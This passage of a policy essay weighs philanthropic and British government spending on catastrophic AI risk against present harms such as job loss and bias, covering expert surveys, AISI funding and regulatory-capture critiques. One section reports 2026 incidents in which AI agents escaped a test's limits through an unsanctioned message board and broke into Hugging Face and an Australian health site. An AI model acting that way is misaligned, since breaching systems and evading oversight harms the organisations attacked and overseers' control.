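To compare the two programmes, we also need a money value for a life. American policymakers use about $10 million, according to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post about a paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand.) At that value, the safety programme returns $800 for every dollar under the first assumption and $8 under the second, while the jobs programme returns $2. Safety research therefore returns more than the jobs programme even if it is a hundred times less effective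 than the donor hoped, but not if it is a thousand times less.

A donor who wants to save lives cheaply would instead compare the safety programme with the charities GiveWell recommends, which save a life for roughly $5,000, as a commenter on the same post pointed out. The optimistic estimate of $12,500 is two and a half times that amount, and the pessimistic estimate is 250 times that amount. The programme looks much better if the donor also counts everyone who might be born in the future, as longtermists do. But the number of future people could be so large that almost any reduction in risk would then beat almost any other use of money, and many people take that as a reason to distrust the method.

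### What experts say about the probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses belonging to people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and analysed 1,580 responses. Half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. A quarter put it at 25% or more.

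The warnings of September 2026 came from a few people who had worked much closer to the newest models. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The next day, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any person. Hubinger was giving a personal view and later said that the risk from today's models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Common Dreams. Chivers (2026) reported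 in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The table compares several of these estimates. The 2023 survey results and a Harvard audience's answers come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 3% estimate comes from a forecasting tournament mentioned in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

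| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median about 3% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in the same tournament | The same | Median 0.38% |
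| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Extinction or disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

These figures are a weak basis for any single estimate. Nobody can calculate the frequency of an event that has never happened, so each answer is a judgement, and the results depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and staff of the leading developers were probably underrepresented because their companies publish less than they used to. In its 2023 round, though, the group found that most kinds of researcher had responded at similar rates. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate its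 methods because of misunderstandings.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. The 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others, asked about automating every occupation, gave 2098. Since two such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, respondents' views about extinction are probably not very exact either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures that run from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and points out that some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power. Estimates can also be misreported. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

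Insiders may know of results their companies haven't published, but people also tend to join safety teams because they are already worried. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said they help the laboratories recruit, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Coxon admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. He may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check an estimate without knowing which steps lead to the disaster.

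People who worry about present harms can also cite these surveys. In the 2024 round, 83% of researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, and around 70% said the same of growing inequality. For powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the figure was 46%. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can, without contradiction, put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes from day to day. Researchers also disagreed about what to do. In 2024, 72% wanted more safety research, but respondents split evenly between those who preferred faster AI development and those who preferred slower. Opinion may have moved since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports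 a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI.

Job displacement also appears in some estimates of catastrophe. IDM describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to democracy or privacy. Even assuming cost-effective precautions, they gave only five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and one of these was inequality and unemployment. The study's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than extinction, since $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. But a funder who cites expert surveys to support work on catastrophic risk should recognise that some of the experts count unemployment among those risks.

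### Acting before the evidence is firm

Governments usually learn from accidents. Flying became safe partly because investigators study crashes and regulators then change the rules. After human extinction, nobody would be left to investigate, and if people had permanently lost control of AI systems, they couldn't correct the mistake. A government that responds badly to job losses will hurt many people, but its successor can raise benefits or repeal a tax. Some funders therefore refuse to wait for proof of catastrophic risk, because it might not come until the disaster happens.

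Coefficient Giving also considers money that reaches organisations now more valuable than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants thinks transformative AI could arrive within the next few years, although she thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if it took much longer. A team set up last year focuses on what to do if it arrives soon.

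Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives an example of evidence arriving late. Experts and superforecasters estimated that if AI matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. Within months, the newest models reached some of those capabilities. A funder who had waited for the test results before training biosecurity researchers would have had very little time. But the test results do not show that the models could cause an epidemic, and the fivefold increase is still a forecast.

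Irreversibility is a good reason to act early on a risk that is reasonably likely. It doesn't determine how much to spend, and it can't replace an estimate of the probability, because people can imagine an endless number of irreversible disasters. Near-term harms can also be permanent for the people who suffer them. An illustrator who gives up her profession at 50 probably won't return to it. Unlike after an irreversible catastrophe, though, other people can still learn from her case and change the law to protect later illustrators.

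### Whether the work is underfunded

In its 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce the risks from AI "profoundly underfunded". It said that philanthropy for reducing climate risk came to between $9 billion and $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Impatient_Longtermist also considered the field far too small but gave a much lower estimate of worldwide spending in 2024, just over $100 million, even though Coefficient alone had committed $168 million.

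The comparison with climate is also out of date. Manifund expects funders to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. If climate funding has stayed the same, it would be five to eight times that amount. Coefficient's comparison would justify spending more on AI only if the two risks are similar in size and money is about as useful against both.

Coefficient's other argument is that it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar its main backer spends on AI safety. That backer, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, leaves some good opportunities to others. For example, some conservative policy groups are a poor fit for it, and a group that lobbies in Brussels is more credible with European money. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from 2024, lists other gaps, including political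 campaigns, which foundations can't support, and many think tanks outside the United States that don't want to appear to be under American influence. The two-to-five range is Coefficient's own estimate, made in an appeal for donations, but good projects plausibly go short of money when one donor dominates a field and has to avoid some of them.

Elsewhere, money no longer seems to be the main constraint. Coefficient is short of grantmakers, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributes the gaps in the field mainly to a lack of promising applications. There may well be much more useful work to do, but new donors can't fund organisations that don't exist yet.

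The funders' formula also implies that rapid growth in funding weakens the case for more. If total funding rises from $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, an extra dollar increases the total by less than a third of the percentage it would have before. For that dollar to do as much good, the risk must look bigger or easier to reduce. Coefficient thinks both have happened, because AI has advanced faster than expected and newer models have given safety researchers better tools. Coefficient may be right, but neglect alone is a weaker reason for more funding than it was in 2016.

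### Objections and replies

The first difficulty is that the calculation depends on numbers nobody can measure. A donor needs to know how much a particular grant would change the likelihood of a catastrophe, but the surveys above only cover how likely one is. Supporters reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the decision, because someone who spends nothing is acting as if the money would achieve nothing. They can also calculate how much the research would need to achieve. In the invented example, with a life valued at $10 million, $1 billion of research would match the jobs programme if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 40 million. This makes the question clearer, but people have no reliable sense of whether a research programme has changed the risk by one in 40 million or one in 40 billion, and which programme is better depends on the answer.

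It is also hard to know whether the research lowers the risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient's grants on AI policy, wrote in 2020 that tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or increase them by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that drawing attention to the dangers would lead to exaggerated press coverage and premature laws. Coefficient can cite tests for hacking and biological risks that government institutes now use, and a training programme that says 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. These show that grants have changed what people do, but not that a catastrophe has become less likely, especially as some of the alumni work for the companies building the most capable models.

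The funders' best reply is that most prevention has this problem. For example, no one can identify a nuclear war that an arms treaty prevented. But researchers can test parts of the solution, such as whether a monitoring system catches a model instructed to evade it. These tests are useful evidence if methods that work on today's models also work on much more capable ones, which nobody can settle until those models exist. Karnofsky once put a lot of weight on the worry that the methods wouldn't work on them, but by 2016 he gave it much less, partly because he had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years.

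The invented example shows that the argument doesn't need future generations, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. This answers another objection, that the funders sacrifice people living now to people who may never exist. Jones makes the same point on a larger scale. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. According to Impatient_Longtermist, he concludes that the United States should spend 1% to 8% of its national income each year on reducing AI's existential risk, even if only people already living count. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, though, so the right budget also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

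When the commenter objected that global health charities save lives far more cheaply, Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing governments. A finance ministry already uses such values to decide whether to pay for safer roads, and it mainly counts its own citizens. That is a fair defence of Jones, but the objection still applies to a private donor who could buy malaria nets instead.

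The argument also doesn't address concerns about who bears the harm, because its formula adds up lives and dollars without giving extra weight to people who are already badly off. Suppose one programme helps 1,000 cleaners keep their homes and another lowers a tiny risk for everyone on Earth, including the rich. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could prefer the first even if the second has a higher expected value. Coefficient's grants for global health reach some of the world's poorest people, but very little of its money goes to the workers and artists who say AI is harming them now.

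The last objection is about who decides how the money is spent, since so much of the field's funding comes from one couple. Coefficient Giving has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. This helps if time is short, but it leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake. Karnofsky listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations in 2016, and the 2025 appeal concedes that Coefficient has blind spots and was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable.

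All private donors choose their own causes, whether they support the arts or AI safety. Coefficient has also paid people to disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen mention two groups it had funded that reached opposing conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons, and an essay contest whose top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged Coefficient's own views. It has appealed for more funders partly to make the field less dependent on it. However, its staff also advise more than 20 other large donors, so new money may follow much the same judgement. The disagreements it pays for are also mostly about how large the catastrophic risks are and how to reduce them, and funding them gives a laid-off translator no say in whether those risks should come first.

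## The argument from security and existing institutions

A government can pay for work on catastrophic AI risk without accepting the private funders' calculations. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in a December 2025 written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the country had to take the possibility seriously. He said AISI's role was to build up evidence so that the government would understand the risks.

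The case for spending can also rest on smaller disasters that officials know more about. In April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the National Cyber Security Centre had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents the previous year, twice as many as the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that costs the country £10 billion. The expected loss is £500 million a year, so a programme costing £60 million a year pays for itself if it reduces that loss by

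£60m ÷ £500m = 12%,

for example by cutting the chance from 5% to 4.4%. Officials can compare such figures with past attacks, at least roughly. A minister who was sure that AI would never threaten humanity could still approve the programme.

### Protection as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Early warning of an epidemic is an example. A company that built a national network for detecting pathogens couldn't charge everyone it protected, so the market provides too little of this protection and governments usually pay for it.

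Cyber defence is only partly a public good. A bank has a strong reason to protect its own computers, but less reason to care about the losses of other firms that an attacker reaches through its systems. Jarvis complained that many companies fail to update their software or take other basic precautions. In the same month, the UK Government promised £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized businesses.

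The case for the state testing AI models is less obvious, since developers already test their own. One argument is that a tester can't judge whether a chatbot's advice on making a nerve agent would work without knowing what does work, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Ben Dewar-Powell, AISI's head of information security, said in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* that the institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe damage and that only the most advanced AI makes possible, and to research where government can add something others can't. The last criterion probably excludes much research on bias, because a university can test a public chatbot for bias without secret information.

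Governments can also negotiate for access to AI models. In September 2026, Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). The British government talked to the White House and restored AISI's access, which a university would have had little chance of doing. But the episode showed that AISI can lose its access whenever an American president objects.

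The public-goods argument can't by itself explain the large gap in British funding between AISI and the AI Economics Institute, because it supports funding both. Reliable knowledge of how AI affects jobs is also a public good, and no single employer will pay to produce it for everyone. The argument also doesn't settle who should pay. Drug companies pay fees to have their medicines assessed, and a government could similarly charge AI developers for testing instead of using taxpayers' money.

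Protection against a dangerous model also crosses borders. Blaise Metreweli, head of the British foreign intelligence agency MI6, said in early December 2026 that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*. If AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, people in Brazil benefit without having paid anything. We would therefore expect countries to leave the expense to others, and most do spend little. National prestige is a plausible reason for Britain's unusually high spending, since Narayan wants Britain to lead the world in AI safety and security.

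### Old institutions for old kinds of harm

In February 2026, Narayan gave the fullest defence of Britain's approach to present harms in oral evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that existing laws on equality and data protection apply in the same way whether a decision comes from AI or from linear regression, a much older statistical method. If an employer's software discriminates against an applicant, the employer is liable.

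Public spending on present harms is hard to see, partly because existing institutions absorb it. When a rejected applicant goes to an employment tribunal, the cost of the hearing goes into the courts' budget with all the others. When an illustrator loses work to an image generator and claims benefits, nobody records the payment as AI spending. A new institute for testing frontier models, by contrast, needs its own staff and budget, which ministers can announce.

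Some politicians prefer this arrangement on principle. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, argued in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) that existing regulators should apply a set of common principles to AI, balanced against their duties to support growth and innovation. He opposed a single AI regulator. This view has some merit because a regulator that already understands lending is probably better able to spot an unfair loan decision than a new body that mainly understands neural networks.

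But a regulator is of limited use if it lacks the money or powers to do its work. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that regulators asked for more money and closer cooperation. The equality regulator has said it lacks the resources to regulate AI as it would wish, according to Local Government Lawyer. In September 2026 the parliamentary committee concluded, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. It also found that the law puts most responsibility on the organisations that use AI and little on those that design it.

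Narayan's own evidence was not very reassuring. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him whether the government had completed a review of the gaps in AI regulation. He said he had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole, and that he could not speak for regulators outside his department. He did say that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots, a gap that ministers had found and were trying to close. He also mentioned a new fund to help regulators build their knowledge of AI.

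The data protection regulator was more confident. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Its view deserves some weight because it applies the law every day. But it is much larger than the equality regulator and has stronger powers, so its confidence is weak evidence about discrimination outside data protection law.

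Existing institutions are a good explanation for the lack of new money on privacy, a fair one for discrimination, and a weaker one for job displacement. A labour ministry can support someone who is out of work, but no existing body is responsible for acting when a firm quietly stops hiring beginners.

### Who gains and who pays

The politics also depend on who would bear the cost. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson distrusted the leading economic theories of how regulatory agencies behave, so in the late 1970s he sent students to study the agencies. He developed his own theory in the last chapter of the resulting 1980 book, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many. People with a lot at stake organise and lobby, while people who stand to gain or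 lose a few pounds usually don't bother.

| Wilson's type | Benefits | Costs | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Spread | Spread | Detecting epidemics at taxpayers' expense |
| Client | Concentrated | Spread | Public investment in British AI companies |
| Entrepreneurial | Spread | Concentrated | Safety duties for a few frontier developers |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Making developers pay authors for training |

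Research grants fall between the majoritarian and client types, because they benefit the public a little and the researchers a lot. In both types, the cost is spread across many people. Britain's original £415 million for security comes to roughly £15 per household, too little to make anyone campaign against it.

Copyright is close to a pure case of interest-group politics. Authors could lose their livelihoods and developers could face enormous bills, so both lobby hard, and a minister who satisfies one group will anger the other. The British government's decision to postpone a choice is what Wilson's theory predicts.

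Measures on job displacement are difficult for a different reason. If a government taxed employers for each job they automated, employers would notice the cost immediately, but many of the people the tax was meant to help would never learn that they might have been hired if the job had not been automated. Funding retraining from general taxation avoids opposition from employers but is expensive. Giving 500,000 workers £10,000 each would cost £5 billion, about 12 times the original security package.

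Wilson's types explain the choice between grants and rules better than the choice between catastrophic and present harms. The AI Economics Institute does publicly funded research and has few obvious opponents, so opposition can't explain why ministers gave it only £23 million. California and New York, meanwhile, have imposed duties on frontier developers, which are few, rich and able to lobby. Wilson's theory allows for such laws when a determined politician wins over the public, often after a scandal. The two laws also demand fairly little, which helps explain why they passed. Laws against sexual deepfakes were easier to pass because the people who make the deepfakes are in no position to hire lobbyists.

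### Investment and the race with China

Many governments also fear that strict rules would drive AI companies away. Liz Kendall, as Britain's technology secretary, said the country was "in a race for the future" (*Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). In April she told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that if Britain retreated from AI, other nations would exploit it to Britain's disadvantage. The opposition Conservatives go further. Their spokesman on AI, Ben Spencer, wants ministers to cut burdens on business, but like the government he doesn't count AISI, a testing institute, as one of them. He wants ministers to protect its "world-leading position", according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

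In the United States the worry is mainly about China. According to TechRadar, the Trump administration won't slow AI development because doing so would give China the lead. A government could reason this way even if it didn't think the technology was safe. Suppose both countries would be better off if both slowed down, but either one would fall behind and face a stronger rival if it slowed down alone. Each then has a reason to continue, whatever the other does, unless they can agree to slow down and check that both do.

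Spending on tests avoids this problem because it doesn't oblige developers to slow down, and it may help them sell their products. A government that wants both growth and safety will prefer a measure that seems to help both. HM Treasury justified the October package partly by saying that greater resilience would give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. Jordan Cummins of the CBI, an employers' group, made a similar point to LBC.

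The fear is more convincing for some rules than for others. A developer can avoid British copyright law by training its model abroad, so a strict copyright rule could drive investment away while doing little to protect authors. A rule on hiring software is harder to escape, because an employer hiring in Leeds has to follow British law wherever the software comes from. The EU faces the same competition and has still given itself the power to fine frontier developers. The fear of losing ground to China is a reason to avoid costly rules of every kind, including rules on catastrophic risk, so it explains the preference for spending over law much better than it explains any preference for addressing remote harms over present ones.

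### Whether the money followed the incidents

If governments spend on AI security because they see threats, their spending should rise after threats become visible. Three incidents in 2026 allow a rough test of this, at least for Britain.

In July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then broke into Hugging Face. They reached the company's production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. An OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government health statistics website in June, although this became public only in September. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records.

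The October incident involved a researcher using AI, not an agent out of control. Ryan Austin, of the security company Calif, used OpenAI's systems to help find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October while they dealt with the flaw, and 32 British government services went offline for a time. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported no successful attacks using the flaw at that point.

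Two days later the Treasury announced its package. The PHP flaw can hardly have caused it, because officials don't design and cost several new programmes in two days. Most of AISI's money came earlier still. The government had announced £340 million of the £460 million, or about three-quarters, by June 2025. Jarvis announced the National Cyber Shield in April 2026, after Anthropic had delayed the release of Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security flaws in common software. (ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) dates the announcement to May, which is still before the July attack.)

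The incidents probably had more effect on the final details. On 28 October the Budget added £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security says will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". That description closely matches what happened at Hugging Face and in Australia. The unit accounts for about 8% of the £479 million for security. The incidents may also have persuaded the Treasury to spend more on programmes that were already planned, but we can't confirm this from the published figures without an earlier draft of the Budget.

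Ministers' language changed more clearly. In February Narayan called the Bletchley summit "a very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks, and welcomed the attention a later summit in India had given to harms such as violence against women. By 12 October he was talking about crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He cited the Australian breach and said a similar one in Britain was likely. He also wanted machines that "leave us human beings in charge", so his concern went beyond ordinary hacking.

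Ministers justified the October package mostly on grounds of security and the economy. The chancellor called national security the first duty of any government. Narayan said Britain could not rely entirely on technology built overseas, and told the BBC that the main political choice was between being "passive in the face of AI" and shaping it in the public interest. These reasons don't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. But ministers choose reasons they expect voters to accept, so they may be understating their concern about extinction or overstating their concern about any of these issues.

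The government was slower to legislate than to spend. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would look at how to report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Ministers found £40 million for a new unit within a few weeks of the speech, but they were still considering whether to make reporting incidents to it mandatory.

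### What "security" covers and what it hides

Much of the British security money would do little to prevent extinction, so someone who considers extinction the main danger could reasonably call most of the package irrelevant. But the security services do treat loss of control as part of their work. The head of MI5, the domestic security agency, has warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. Metreweli went further in December, describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, as imminent. A unit that learns to detect and stop a rogue agent in a hospital network would also learn something relevant to more capable agents, though perhaps not enough to stop them.

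The same broad word can cover harms to ordinary people. In the week of Metreweli's speech, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later. The department pays unemployment benefits, so the people who need it include those who have lost their jobs to AI.

A more serious objection is that treating AI as a security matter moves decisions away from the public. Staff who test models with classified information can't publish everything they find. Because AISI relies on companies' cooperation, outsiders may not learn what it asked a developer to fix or whether the developer did so. By contrast, a rejected job applicant can challenge an employer in an open tribunal. In a Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief, a peer worried that AISI studies what AI does rather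 than what it should do, and proposed a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s.

Treating AI agents as hostile intruders can also distract from the companies that built them. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable told TechRadar that calling the agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, but no developer had been punished as of TechRadar's October report.

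Some secrecy is unavoidable. If AISI published exactly which questions produced useful advice on a pathogen, it would give attackers the same help. Narayan also argues that AISI has better access to unreleased models than any comparable body, and sees no evidence that a statute would improve that access. He may be right, because developers might share less with an institute that could fine them. But voluntary access survived Trump's objection in September only after a diplomatic effort, and ministers could require developers to report incidents without changing how AISI tests models. Polo warned that even the reporting rules under consideration might apply only to the operators of essential services. A hospital would then have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company that made the agent would not have to report anything.

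## The argument that industry interests set the agenda

Critics of the AI industry say governments pay for tests and put off rules because this suits the companies. They accuse developers of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms get regulation shaped to serve them rather than the public. Advocates for workers and minorities make this accusation, as do the American vice president and conservative columnists who want hardly any regulation. These critics agree on little else, and they don't all mean the same thing by regulatory capture.

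### Four ways in which talk of danger could help developers

The best-known version of this argument is that warnings about the future distract lawmakers from harms for which developers could be liable now. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026), Kayser-Bril compares AI developers with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to a much larger harm that might come later, which makes a present harm such as a biased hiring program look minor.

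Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that corporate laboratories' reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", while existing systems contribute to wrongful arrests and wage theft. Ryan Calo, a law professor, suggested a motive in Undark in 2023. He argued that companies would need a lot of staff and money to correct bias or deal with lost jobs. He expected "mitigating the risk of extinction" to require little more than some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to friendly university laboratories.

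Kayser-Bril also accuses developers of presenting themselves as the only people able to control what they have made. If lawmakers believe this, they will leave the rules to the companies. Hanna and Bender cite the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments that the two critics call toothless. Anthropic has long justified its existence with the related argument that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those who build it.

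Conservatives are more worried about competition. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) argues that audits and federal approvals would protect Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI from competitors that can't afford lawyers. As a hypothetical example, a safety rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half from a start-up with $10 million. Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) adds that a licensing system could make open-source AI impossible, because nobody controls what happens to a model once anyone can download and modify it.

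Two senior members of the Trump administration have said similar things, though not quite what people attribute to them. In September 2026, IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* reported that Vice President JD Vance had asked why the leading companies wanted the government to regulate them. He told a podcast, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", and complained that companies facing AI-assisted hacking couldn't get the tools to defend themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the large laboratories must not have "regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Channel 4 News summarised both men as seeing a cynical plot to squash smaller companies. That goes beyond Vance's quoted remarks, in which he accused the developers of hypocrisy. He also called for Congress and the White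 House to agree on rules.

Bessent also said that the laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability. In the essay that prompted his remarks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something much smaller, a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety between companies. But OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, so Bessent's description fits OpenAI's record better than it fits Amodei's essay.

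The last claim is that "doomsaying is great marketing," as Calo wrote, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful, and any business that doesn't buy it will worry about being left behind. GZERO Media, the outlet founded by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, applied this argument to Anthropic and OpenAI, which in September 2026 were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending enormous sums, much of it borrowed, on data centres.

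Since these claims predict different behaviour, the record can support some of them and not others.

| Claim | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Distraction | Developers bring up extinction when lawmakers propose rules on present harms, and the rules get weaker |
| Guardian | Developers prefer voluntary promises and resist outside control |
| Barrier to rivals | The largest developers support costly rules that also bind small ones |
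| Marketing | Warnings help to sell models or shares, and developers avoid warnings that would cost them money |

### The history behind the distraction claim

In support of his argument, Kayser-Bril writes that until recently, policymakers who discussed AI's risks meant proven ones. He cites American documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021, which he says never mention societal collapse. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated that May's statement on extinction and praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

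This is partly right. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was about health, safety and fundamental rights, and von der Leyen did repeat the statement. But the Obama White House's main report on AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), describes machines escaping human control and mentions extinction as the worst outcome. It advises that these long-term worries should have little influence on current policy. American officials had therefore heard of the danger and set it aside, which still supports Kayser-Bril's broader point that their priorities later changed.

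The European dates fit this argument less well. In the same 2023 speech, von der Leyen urged legislators to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. They agreed on it that December and kept its rules on hiring and lending software. In November 2025, more than two years after the speech, the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which postponed those rules.

Kayser-Bril also suspects that the executives who signed the pause letter of March 2023 wanted to divert attention from the Act, since none of them paused. Suspicion of Elon Musk is reasonable, because he signed the letter and started his own AI company the same year. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had the most to gain from a diversion, did not sign. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it together.

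### What developers have said about particular laws

Companies' positions on actual bills are better evidence than their open letters, because a bill would cost them something.

| Measure | Support in the industry | Opposition or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it |
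| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count; Andreessen Horowitz disliked the precedent for state regulation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it | xAI signed only the chapter on safety; Meta refused to sign |
| Ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |

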